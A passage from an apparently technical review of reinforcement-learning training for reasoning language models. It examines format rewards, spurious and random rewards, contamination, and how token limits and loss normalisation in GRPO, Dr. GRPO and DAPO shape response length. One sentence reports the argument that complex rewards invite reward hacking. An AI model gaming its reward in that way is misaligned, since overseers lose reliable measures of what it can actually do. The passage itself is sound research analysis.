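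Their explanation is that many base models can't follow the format at the start, so the penalty falls on many correct solutions. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct but unboxed, four are wrong but boxed, and two are wrong and unboxed. Under the strict penalty, the two correct responses get an advantage of −1.00 and the four wrong boxed ones get +1.00. Training then makes the only correct solutions in the group less likely. Their explanation doesn't account for the late decline of Qwen-2.5-7B, which had little trouble with the format.

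The experiment covers one harsh penalty and two models, so it is weak evidence about milder designs. Qwen3.5-9B-Base still improved when trained with Vero's format reward, which has a weight of 0.2 and allows half credit, gaining an average of 12.9 points over 30 visual benchmarks and 14.1 points on those in science and mathematics.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left out the format reward. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. After a tenth as many training steps, their 32-billion-parameter model did better on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 than a model DeepSeek had trained from the same base. To their surprise, the base model was likely to follow the requested format from the start, and it soon did so almost routinely. They also argue that a more complicated reward creates more opportunities for reward hacking.

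Layout still mattered in their training. The prompt describes the tags and opens the reasoning tag for the model, and the reward function reads the answer only from between the answer tags. A correct answer anywhere else gets no reward, so the layout requirement acts as a gate. The experiment shows that a separate reward for layout is unnecessary if the model can follow the prompt reasonably often. If the model almost never produces the layout, a gate can't teach it, because there are almost no rewarded responses to reinforce. A small additive reward or a simpler prompt is probably better in that case. Zeng and colleagues chose simpler prompts for their weaker models because complex ones often made training unstable.

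### Gains without correct answers

A model that learns the format during training can score higher on a benchmark without getting better at mathematics. Rewarding the format alone tests this directly. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Spurious Rewards*, as part of a larger experiment with rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

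| Reward | What earns a 1 | MATH-500 at step 150 | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 78.2% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.4% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 73.6% | +24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of 50% | 65.0% | +21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty box | 71.4% | +13.8 |

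At step 150, the format reward had produced 76% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. By step 300 the share was 47%, so it depends on the training step at which it is measured. The random reward took longer to work but ended up producing a larger gain than the format reward.

Shao and colleagues found that training mainly changed how the model solved problems, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of what RLVR teaches is layout. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without only 28.0%. Training made code more common whichever reward they used, and for most of the rewards its share reached about 90% within 15 steps. When the reward was for correct answers, the share later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary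 language.

Two further experiments suggest that the code was a cause of the improvement. Starting every response with a sentence that announced a solution in Python raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without the word "python", it no longer improved the model. The gain from rewarding boxes therefore came largely from a method the model already had. The incorrect reward still worked with the same restriction, though less well on harder problems. Shao and colleagues think it also reinforces other useful habits, such as repeating less. It may also act partly as a format reward, because a response can match the wrong label only if the program can extract an answer from it.

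Random rewards are harder to explain, since they raise and lower any given behaviour equally often. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the clip in GRPO's formula, which limits increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.9, an ε of 0.2 puts the upper limit at 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so the clip never blocks an increase for this token, but it still blocks decreases below 0.72. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, the random reward gave no reliable improvement, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance.

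### Results for other models

Most of these gains disappeared outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, clearly improved only when rewarded for correct answers, and its performance changed little with the uninformative rewards. The Llama models improved little or got worse with those rewards.

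The effect of code differs in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses, but was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version, also did worse with code. A format reward on its own lowered its score, but a format reward that excluded Python raised it by 8.9 points. The same format reward can therefore help or harm, depending on which of the model's habits it reinforces.

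In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn more strongly that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability. They recommend testing a training method on several model families and comparing it with format-only and random rewards.

### How the starting score affects the gain

A gain also depends on the score before training, which is surprisingly uncertain for base models. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Zeng and colleagues measured it at 63.6%. After training on correct answers, the two groups had almost the same result, 78.5% and 80.2%. The gains were therefore 29.1 and 16.6 points, and nearly all of the difference comes from the starting score.

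The prompt may explain much of this. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe a prompt unrelated to the task that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did. Some of the apparent learning in these experiments may therefore be recovery from a prompt that didn't suit the model. A fair comparison would give the untrained model the best prompt available, but few of the published gains on base models are measured against that baseline.

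### Did the models remember the answers?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning the test questions were in the model's original training data. A spurious reward might then make the model recall answers it had already seen.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and examines random rewards, rewards for wrong answers only, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. But the answer could also change from wrong to right by chance, or because the model boxed it or used code.

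By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training sets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes it less likely that the model had already seen the training problems, but it doesn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's token probabilities are.

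The data from Shao and colleagues are mixed on whether contamination explains the gains. On the 2024 AIME, the format, random and incorrect rewards each raised the score by about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this pattern from contamination, although each exam has only 30 problems. But the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions changed, which simple recall of answers can't explain. When the same questions were given a different story, it stopped using code. It may have learned a method for familiar types of question instead of the individual answers.

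### Separating format errors from reasoning errors

Yin and colleagues measured more directly how much of the gain was format learning, by sorting a model's mistakes before and after training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 problems from MATH, using a rule-based verifier that reads the last boxed answer. For comparison, they also trained the base model on questions from many fields with a language model as the verifier, and on mathematics or chat prompts with a learned reward model that was not given a reference answer.

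A second language model labelled each wrong response on MATH-500 as a format error or a reasoning error. Yin and colleagues kept the format label only if the correct answer appeared either in the extracted answer, after they removed the units, or near the end of the response. They then hand-checked the remaining format errors from the base model and the four trained models.

| Model | Correct | Format errors | Reasoning errors |
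|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, untrained | 71.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% |
| Mathematics, rule-based verifier | 79.8% | 0.6% | 19.6% |
| Many fields, model verifier | 77.6% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 0.4% | 20.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| General-Reasoner-4B | 77.0% | 4.4% | 18.6% |

With the rule-based verifier, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Fewer format errors account for 1.2 points and fewer reasoning errors for the other 7.0, so about 15% of the gain came from format. The last row shows an earlier model trained on far more data. It made the fewest reasoning errors, but format errors lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points, so it scored lower than most of the others.

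The 15% is probably a low estimate of what people usually mean by learning the format. Yin and colleagues counted a response as a reasoning error if it repeated itself endlessly or merely restated the problem, so learning to finish a response cleanly counts as better reasoning. The early results suggest that this matters. After only 4 of the 60 training iterations, the model's score had risen 4 points, from 71.6% to 75.6%, but fixing every format error could have added only 1.8 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the same early model scored 7.3%, down from 58.5% before training, and then 81.1% four epochs later. Yin and colleagues attribute such early swings mostly to how quickly each run learns the response format.

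The pass@k metric can also help distinguish formatting gains from reasoning gains. If a model can solve a problem but boxes its answer only 30% of the time, it succeeds in 30% of single attempts but almost certainly at least once in 32. A gain that came only from better formatting should nearly disappear at a high k, unless the untrained model never used the format. On 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, training on mathematics raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3% for one attempt and from 33.3% to 38.9% for 32 attempts, so most of the gap remained. The result is less stable for single exams, and on the 2026 exam the untrained model scored higher at 32 attempts, with 36.7% against 30.0%. Zeng and colleagues found a larger and more lasting gap for Mistral-Small-24B, with the trained model staying 13 to 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 with up to 128 attempts per problem.

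## What happens to response length when only correctness is rewarded?

When the reward doesn't depend on length, responses may grow, shrink or stay about the same length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and Zeng and colleagues saw growth in nine of their ten base models, all except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, on the DeepScaleR problems. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ThinkPrune* that its responses were much shorter than those of the model it started from. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, also saw responses shorten while training on those problems. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, length on MATH-500 hardly changed.

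| Run | Starting model | Change in tokens | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, 671 billion parameters | Steady growth | Average on training problems |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B (Zeng and colleagues) | Base model | About 300 to over 1,200 | Average on several benchmarks |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Yin and colleagues) | Base model | 466 to between 433 and 557 | Median on MATH-500 |
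| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 | 15,484 to 9,463 | Average on AIME |
| ExpThink's preliminary run | Reasoning model | About 8,000 to 6,300 | Average on training problems |

### The starting model

A model's response length before training explains much of this pattern. DeepSeek-Math-7B initially wrote about 300 tokens per response, which left little room for checking or a second attempt. Its responses passed 1,200 tokens within 80 training steps, while its accuracy rose steeply.

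DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long responses. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the distilled model averaged 5,560 tokens on MATH-500, although many of the problems there need fewer than 1,000. After Luo and colleagues trained it, the average was 3,084 tokens, and accuracy over four benchmarks had risen from 56.8% to 65.7%. Accuracy improved in both cases, although one model's responses became four times as long and the other's shrank by almost half. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started from the same distilled model in *FastCuRL*. They adjusted the token limit and selected training problems by prompt length, and they also report better scores with more concise reasoning.

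The habits a model brings to training matter too. Zeng and colleagues first trained Mistral-Small-24B to imitate short written solutions, for either 100 or 500 steps, and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. The imitation raised the model's starting score, but its accuracy and response length both levelled off below those of the run that started from the base model. The shortfall was greater after 500 steps than after 100.

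Yin and colleagues report the smallest change in response length. Qwen3-4B-Base had a median of 466 tokens on MATH-500, and the trained versions had medians between 433 and 557. That range covers all of their training runs, including several that used a learned reward model, so only part of it is evidence about accuracy rewards. Their limit of 3,072 tokens probably didn't hold the median down, since it was far above the typical response length. The run with the rule-based verifier gained 8.2 points in accuracy, so accuracy on problems of this difficulty can evidently improve considerably without longer responses.

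### The difficulty of the problems

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty with three training sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with the lowest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, the medium set used levels 1 to 4, and the hard set used levels 3 to 5. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote shorter responses when trained on easier problems, and on the easy set its responses became shorter than they were before training. Its accuracy was also lower when the training problems were easier, so the shorter responses were not simply more efficient.

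The weaker Mistral-7B, by contrast, rarely found a correct answer on the hard set, and its responses became much longer, with no gain in accuracy, until training broke down. Long responses can therefore come from problems that are demanding but solvable, or from problems that are too hard for the model to solve.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. Response length collapsed when the model was trained only on the ViRL39K problem set, but grew when the training data also included the competition problems that ByteDance had assembled for DAPO. The model and algorithm were the same in both runs, so the data must account for the difference. The paper's explanation is that response length shifts toward the length of the responses that are more often correct on the training problems.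 This fits the results on difficulty, although the two mixtures probably differ in more than difficulty.

Difficulty can also distort the average response length, because discarding all-correct groups removes mostly easy problems with short solutions. Suppose half of a batch consists of easy problems with 500-token responses and half of hard ones with 2,000-token responses. If filtering drops the easy half, the average rises from 1,250 tokens to 2,000, although no response has changed. *NGRPO* (2025) found a similar effect. Filtering made the responses in DAPO's training batches longer, while responses to a fixed set of evaluation problems steadily became shorter under DAPO, GRPO and PPO.

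### Averages and minimums

An average also mixes finished responses with those that ran into the token limit. Base models often fail to stop, and training usually corrects this quickly. Yin and colleagues' figures for Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended conversation, show how large the effect can be:

| | Untrained Qwen3-4B-Base | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,444 | 861 |
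| Median length | 613 | 734 |
| Responses that hit the 4,096-token cap | 25.6% | 3.2% |

The average response length fell by 40% while the median rose by 20%. Before training, 25.6% of responses hit the 4,096-token cap, and these contributed about 1,049 tokens to the average of 1,444 (0.256 × 4,096). Excluding capped responses, the average length grew from roughly 530 tokens to roughly 750. The overall average fell because the model learned to stop, even though its finished responses got longer. This example does not use mathematics problems, but the same arithmetic applies to any base model that tends to run on. Zeng and colleagues report the share of cut-off responses separately from the average length of finished ones. For most of their models, the cut-off share was below 5% and finished responses still grew, so most of the growth in their experiments came from longer finished responses.

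Bian and colleagues tracked the shortest correct response found so far for each problem, as well as average response length. Over about 55 training steps, average length fell from around 8,000 to 6,300 tokens, while the length of the shortest correct response, averaged over problems, fell from around 5,500 to 1,000. They conclude that the model can solve problems far more briefly than it usually does, and that ordinary training makes no use of this.

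Part of this large gap comes from how Bian and colleagues measured it. The length of the shortest correct response so far can never rise, and it would fall with more samples even if the model never changed. If 10% of a model's correct responses to a problem are under 1,000 tokens, the chance of having seen at least one that short is 57% after 8 correct responses and 99% after 40. Some of the very short correct responses may also be lucky guesses. Bian and colleagues present the run as an example of standard training, but they say it used the setup of their main experiments, whose reward favours short answers. The reward may therefore have pushed the average length down.

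Their observation fits how an accuracy reward works. GRPO gives a correct 1,000-token response the same advantage as a correct 6,000-token response in the same group. A few short correct responses therefore do little to change the average length unless short responses are also correct more often.

### The case that longer responses reflect useful checking

DeepSeek interprets R1-Zero's growth in response length as the model learning to spend more effort on a problem by checking its work and trying other approaches. An example from Hou and colleagues shows why a reward that ignores length could have this effect. Someone walks four miles every third day, and the task is to find the fewest miles they could walk in February. Starting on day 1 gives walks on days 1, 4, 7 and so on through 28, which is ten walks and 40 miles. Starting on day 2 gives only nine walks, so the correct answer is 36.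 A model that first counts from day 1 can get the problem right only if it goes on to check whether a lower total is possible.

Suppose a model's first attempt is right 40% of the time, and a check raises this to 70%. If four responses in a group of eight include a check, we would expect about 2.8 correct responses among those four and 1.6 among the others. Checks then appear in 64% of the correct responses but only 33% of the wrong ones. Rewarding correct responses therefore makes checking more common, and responses get longer because checks add text.

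Several findings support this account:

- R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together over thousands of steps. At one point during training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model reconsidered its work.
- When DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. If the extra tokens had been padding, there would be little reason for accuracy to rise.
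- Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for specific kinds of reasoning in responses to olympiad problems. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from almost none of the responses to about half. In one response, the trained model substituted its solution back into the original equation, found that it failed and looked for another.
- For DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, verification and working through cases became about three to four times as common, and this increase tracked the growth in finished responses.

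The results for Mistral-Small-24B are probably the best evidence, because the model rarely checked its work before training, and the trained model still outperformed the untrained one with up to 128 attempts per problem. Zeng and colleagues also used a loss that weights every token equally, so GRPO's averaging within each response, which some researchers blame for growth in length, can't explain their results.

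But the same study contains counterexamples. In most of the Qwen2.5 models, responses became longer while reflection became no more frequent. Zeng and colleagues think these models already reasoned well and benefited from slightly more of the same kind of reasoning. Mistral-7B's longer responses were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Length alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an increase in length is weak evidence of better reasoning unless someone has also read or classified the responses.

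*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that responses grow longer because of the training setup, in particular because it gives every token the same credit and scales the loss by length, and that researchers have mistaken this growth for improved reasoning. That may well explain part of the growth in some runs, but not why a model that almost never verified its answers came to do so in half of its responses.

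The jump at step 8,200 also has more than one possible explanation. A looser limit lets longer searches finish, but it also stops training from treating sound, unfinished solutions as failures, which could improve the model by itself. Either way, the old limit had been holding length down, even though the reward didn't penalize length.

### How a token limit discourages length

A response cut off at the token limit normally receives no reward, so the training algorithm treats it like a wrong one, even if every step in it was sound.

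Take a group of eight responses to a problem that the model solves reliably, where five finish within the limit and three need more room. Without the limit, all eight would be correct and the group would teach nothing. With the limit, five responses earn 1 and three earn 0. The advantages are:

- finished within the limit: +√(3/5) = +0.77
- cut off: −√(5/3) = −1.29

All eight solutions were on their way to the right answer and differ only in length, but the longer ones were cut off, so the update makes them less likely. Without the cutoff, the group would have had no effect. It now trains the model to write shorter responses, even though the reward has no length term. A format reward that requires a boxed answer at the end strengthens this effect, because a cut-off response misses that reward too.

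Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, were worried about the effect of their own token limit, so they published data on it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a maximum of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the responses were cut off at the beginning, but that share fell quickly and stayed low. Responses became shorter at first under every method they compared, and later recovered a little length under the methods designed to keep the model's token choices varied. The researchers say the limit may implicitly select against very long responses.

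The tenth of responses that are cut off can matter to the average length because they are the longest. At 3,072 tokens each, they contribute 307 tokens to the average. If the model learned to finish them in 1,000 tokens and changed nothing else, the average would drop by about 207. The limit may also have contributed to the result of Bounhar and colleagues, whose model's responses became about half as long without a length penalty. More than 15% of its responses were initially cut off at a limit of 16,000 tokens.

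Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, deliberately use this effect and call cutting responses off the simplest length penalty. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a distilled model that writes long responses, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response. At the start, all 16 responses received no reward on nearly half of the problems, mainly because none finished within the limit. The model therefore learned mostly from problems it could already solve briefly. Later in training, all 16 responses were correct on close to 40% of the problems.

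In one of these runs, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the 4,000-token limit. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the easy problems that dominated the batches. When they discarded groups whose responses were all correct or all wrong, length dropped quickly, then rose until the model was using most of the limit. Response length can therefore vary considerably under the same limit, depending on which problems supply the training signal.

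### Limits that widen and limits that shrink

DeepScaleR's length limit started low and rose in stages, mainly to save money. Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, while their staged version took 3,800 hours. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the model's information page, gives the schedule and states that the reward included no partial credit. The AIME scores below come from *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the page for a later programming model from the same project.

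| Training steps | Token limit | AIME score reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,040 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 1,040 to 1,520 | 16,000 | 38% |
| From 1,520 | 24,000 | 43% |

The starting model averaged 15,484 tokens on AIME when it had room to finish, almost twice the first limit. The training set included AIME problems from earlier years, so many attempts must have hit the limit and counted as failures. Most of DeepScaleR's shortening therefore probably happened in the first stage, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the accuracy reward alone. There is no matching run with a generous limit to show how much the limit and the reward each contributed, because the schedule was designed to avoid the compute such a run would need.

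*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) raised its limit from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens and states that this prevents excessive growth in length and saves time. Its reward also includes a length penalty, so the effect of the limit is again hard to isolate.

In ThinkPrune, the limit shrinks. Hou and colleagues kept DeepSeek's basic approach of rewarding correct answers and changed only the point at which the program cuts a response off. They trained on 2,470 competition problems with limits of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens, or with all three in succession. They then tested the models with a limit of 32,768, so that nothing forced the responses to be short. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

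| Limit in training | Tokens on MATH-500 | Tokens on AIME | Average accuracy, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5,560 | 15,484 | 56.8% |
| 4,000 | 2,709 | 8,301 | 58.2% |
| 3,000 | 2,557 | 7,968 | 57.1% |
| 2,000 | 2,356 | 7,574 | 56.9% |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 1,938 | 5,631 | 57.4% |

Each tighter limit shortened responses, and the gradual schedule shortened them most, by almost two thirds on both tests. On AIME, the models wrote well past their training limit when the test allowed it, and they still wrote about three times as much as on MATH-500, so they had not simply learned to stop at a certain point.

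This model kept its accuracy, but two models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning lost some. With the gradual schedule, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview fell from 65.7% to 63.2%, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, fell from 85.6% to 82.4%. The distilled model probably still had easy gains to make, which may have hidden a similar loss. It finished at 57.4%, well below the 65.7% that Luo and colleagues reached from the same starting point, although they trained on a far larger set of problems.

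ThinkPrune does not isolate the effect of the token limit. The prompt states how many tokens the model may use, which could shorten responses by itself. Hou and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on a validation set. Both choices exaggerate how much an unannounced limit would shorten responses.

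### What to do with responses that reach the limit

*DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance, describes the usual penalty for cut-off responses as a source of noise, because it can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. The paper tests two alternatives.

One option is to leave cut-off responses out of the loss, so the model learns nothing from them. The paper calls this overlong filtering, and others call it masking. Adding it to plain GRPO raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%.

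The other is a graded penalty that begins before the limit. For a response of L tokens, the program adds the following to the accuracy reward of +1 or −1:

- up to 16,384 tokens: 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens: −(L − 16,384)/4,096

The graded penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a response of 18,432 tokens and 1 for a response that reaches the limit of 20,480. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The team made the changes one after another, so the two gains can't be used to compare the two methods directly.

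The choice changes what the model learns from the same responses. The table below shows the advantages in a group of eight responses with a limit of 20,480 tokens. The values for masking assume that the cut-off response is also left out of the group's mean and standard deviation.

| Response | Cut-off counts as wrong | Cut-off masked | DAPO's graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens (4) | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.83 |
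| Correct, 18,432 tokens (1) | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens (2) | −1.29 | −1.58 | −0.94 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens (1) | −1.29 | none | −1.82 |

Only the graded penalty distinguishes between correct responses of different lengths, giving the longer one less than half the advantage of the others. It also gives the cut-off response a negative advantage about twice as large as that of an ordinary wrong answer. It is an explicit length penalty, although it has no effect on responses under 16,384 tokens. A run that follows the complete DAPO recipe includes this penalty, but if a paper describes its method only as DAPO, readers can't tell whether the penalty was used.

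Counting cut-off responses as wrong creates length pressure even without a penalty term, unless very few responses reach the limit. Masking them comes closest to neutral, but the model still never receives credit for a correct solution longer than the limit, so it has no direct incentive to write one. If the program masks a cut-off response but still counts its reward of 0 in the group's mean, the finished correct responses keep their larger advantage of +0.77, and some of the length pressure remains.

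In comparisons, these treatments affected response length as expected. *VL Norm* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, using DAPO with masking, with the graded penalty or with neither. Masking gave the longest responses and the graded penalty the shortest. *Part I* (2025) found that with a limit of 20,000 tokens, models trained with masking tended to write longer responses than those trained without it. The DeepScaleR team also adopted masking for its later programming models, saying it aimed to preserve long reasoning. One of these models, DeepCoder, was trained with a limit of 32,000 tokens and could use 64,000 after training.

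Training against long wrong responses seems to help considerably in keeping length down. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested GFPO, which samples 16 responses to each problem and trains only on the 8 shortest. Two small models wrote longer responses with GFPO than with DAPO without a length penalty, although the paper that introduced GFPO had reported that it made responses shorter. The suggested explanation is that discarding the longest responses also discards the long wrong ones, so training no longer discourages them.

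## Can the loss function favour long or short responses by itself?

The loss function sets how strongly each token in a response affects the update, and most versions involve the response's length. A response ends when the model generates a special end token, so training can shorten responses directly by making that token more likely. It can also change their length indirectly by favouring reasoning that takes more or fewer tokens. Several papers derive length effects from the formulas, but some of the derivations contradict each other.

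### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO averages the loss within each response, so each token in a response with advantage A and length L gets a weight of A/L. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind DLER, argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this penalises long wrong responses less than short ones. For example, if two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.00116 in a 500-token response but only −0.00029 in a 2,000-token response. So among wrong responses, training favours long ones. Among correct responses, it favours short ones because their tokens get a larger positive weight.

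"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" argues that dividing the loss by response length penalises long wrong responses less per token. It suggests this may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many readers took as a sign of developing reasoning. The paper also objects to dividing by the group's standard deviation, since this gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

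Their fix comes from deriving the update from the goal of training, which is to maximise the expected reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ) ]

where R is the reward of a response and ∇ log π(oₜ) is the change in parameters that makes token t more likely. The formula sums over the tokens and never divides by their number. Subtracting a constant from R doesn't change the expected result. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the changes that would make each response more likely cancel on average. If the constant is the group's mean reward, each token gets a weight of

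(reward − mean) / C

Here C is the same number for every response, such as the token limit. Liu and colleagues call this version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". The group's mean reward includes the response's own reward, but this only scales the whole update by a fixed factor.

Liu and colleagues tested the fix, Dr. GRPO, against GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from MATH and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, the wrong responses of the model trained with Dr. GRPO were also much shorter. Similarly, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GRPO raised both accuracy and length, while Dr. GRPO limited the length. They report no loss of reasoning performance, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B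 reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after training with Dr. GRPO.

These results support the argument, but Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from dividing by length and how much from reweighting easy and hard problems. Responses also grew early in training under Dr. GRPO, so dividing by length is not the only cause of growth.

The same division may affect experiments that didn't use GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five public implementations of PPO they examined, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

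*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that the length bias should make GRPO favour short responses when training uses only correct ones, and long responses when it uses only wrong ones. The paper compared these two kinds of training, then repeated the comparison with the unbiased version of GRPO. The trends in performance stayed the same, so the length bias didn't explain why the two kinds of training led to different accuracy.

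### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO sums the loss over every token in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes GRPO as making the tokens of a long response share one reward, and DAPO as giving every token in every response equal weight.

Consider a group with two correct responses of 400 tokens and six wrong ones of 1,000, or 6,800 tokens altogether:

| | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
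|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a token | A / its response's length | A / all tokens in the group | (reward − mean) / constant |
| Each correct response's share, before advantages | 12.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Each wrong response's share, before advantages | 12.5% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Push on a correct token compared with a wrong one | 7.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Longer-than-average responses have more total influence under DAPO than under GRPO, as *HISPO* (2026) also points out. Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO push the model in exactly the same direction. Their relative weighting of groups can differ, because DAPO's formula divides by each group's token count, which gives each token less weight on problems with long responses. Software that averages over the whole batch removes this difference. DAPO also keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

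*DAPO* gives two reasons for averaging the loss over tokens. Under GRPO's averaging, a model learns too little from good long solutions and is penalised too little for the gibberish and repetition that often fill very long responses. In ByteDance's runs, this had led to unhealthy growth in length. Averaging over tokens raised the AIME score only from 41% to 42%, but the team valued it for more stable training and healthier growth in length.

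Verma (2026), in the practitioners' handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, attributes the bias that Dr. GRPO removed to DAPO's method of averaging over tokens. According to one chapter, this method spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly, and averaging within each response first fixes the problem.

When all tokens have equal weight, a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets the same penalty per token as one of 500, and four times the total penalty. The penalty per token shrinks with length only if the software first averages the loss over the tokens in each response. GRPO's original formula includes this step, which Liu and colleagues removed.

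An earlier chapter of the handbook describes the bias correctly and presents DAPO's averaging as a way to stop long responses from diluting their own signal. It then cautions that this "token-level loss" may differ from the token average in training software. But Verma's code for the token average is DAPO's formula applied to a batch. Verma is right that this averaging gives long responses more influence, which can increase length if those responses are also correct. But if someone followed the handbook's advice because wrong responses were getting longer, they would reintroduce the division that favours long wrong responses.

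Experimental results also differ on the direction of the effect. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's averaging consistently produced longer responses than GRPO's, without necessarily improving accuracy. It suggests that the model writes more to collect more reward because it gets feedback at every token. That doesn't follow from the formula, because the model still receives one reward per response, regardless of length. A likelier explanation is that the effect of averaging over tokens depends on which responses in the group are long.

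### When the pushes don't cancel

Han and colleagues derive a rule for the net effect. Every response that finishes contains one end token and L − 1 ordinary tokens. Making an ordinary token more likely leaves less probability for stopping at that point, so it favours longer responses, while making the end token more likely favours shorter ones. They count each ordinary token as +A and the end token as −A. With equal weights for all tokens, the net lengthening pressure of a group is

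Φ = Σᵢ Aᵢ(Lᵢ − 2) = Σᵢ AᵢLᵢ

The 2 drops out because the advantages in a group add up to zero. For rewards of 1 and 0, this becomes

Φ = Nσ(L_correct − L_incorrect)

where N is the group size, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the last two terms are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses. If correct responses are longer than wrong ones, training lengthens responses, and if they are shorter, it shortens them.

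For the group in the table above, σ is 0.433, so

Φ = 8 × 0.433 × (400 − 1,000) ≈ −2,078

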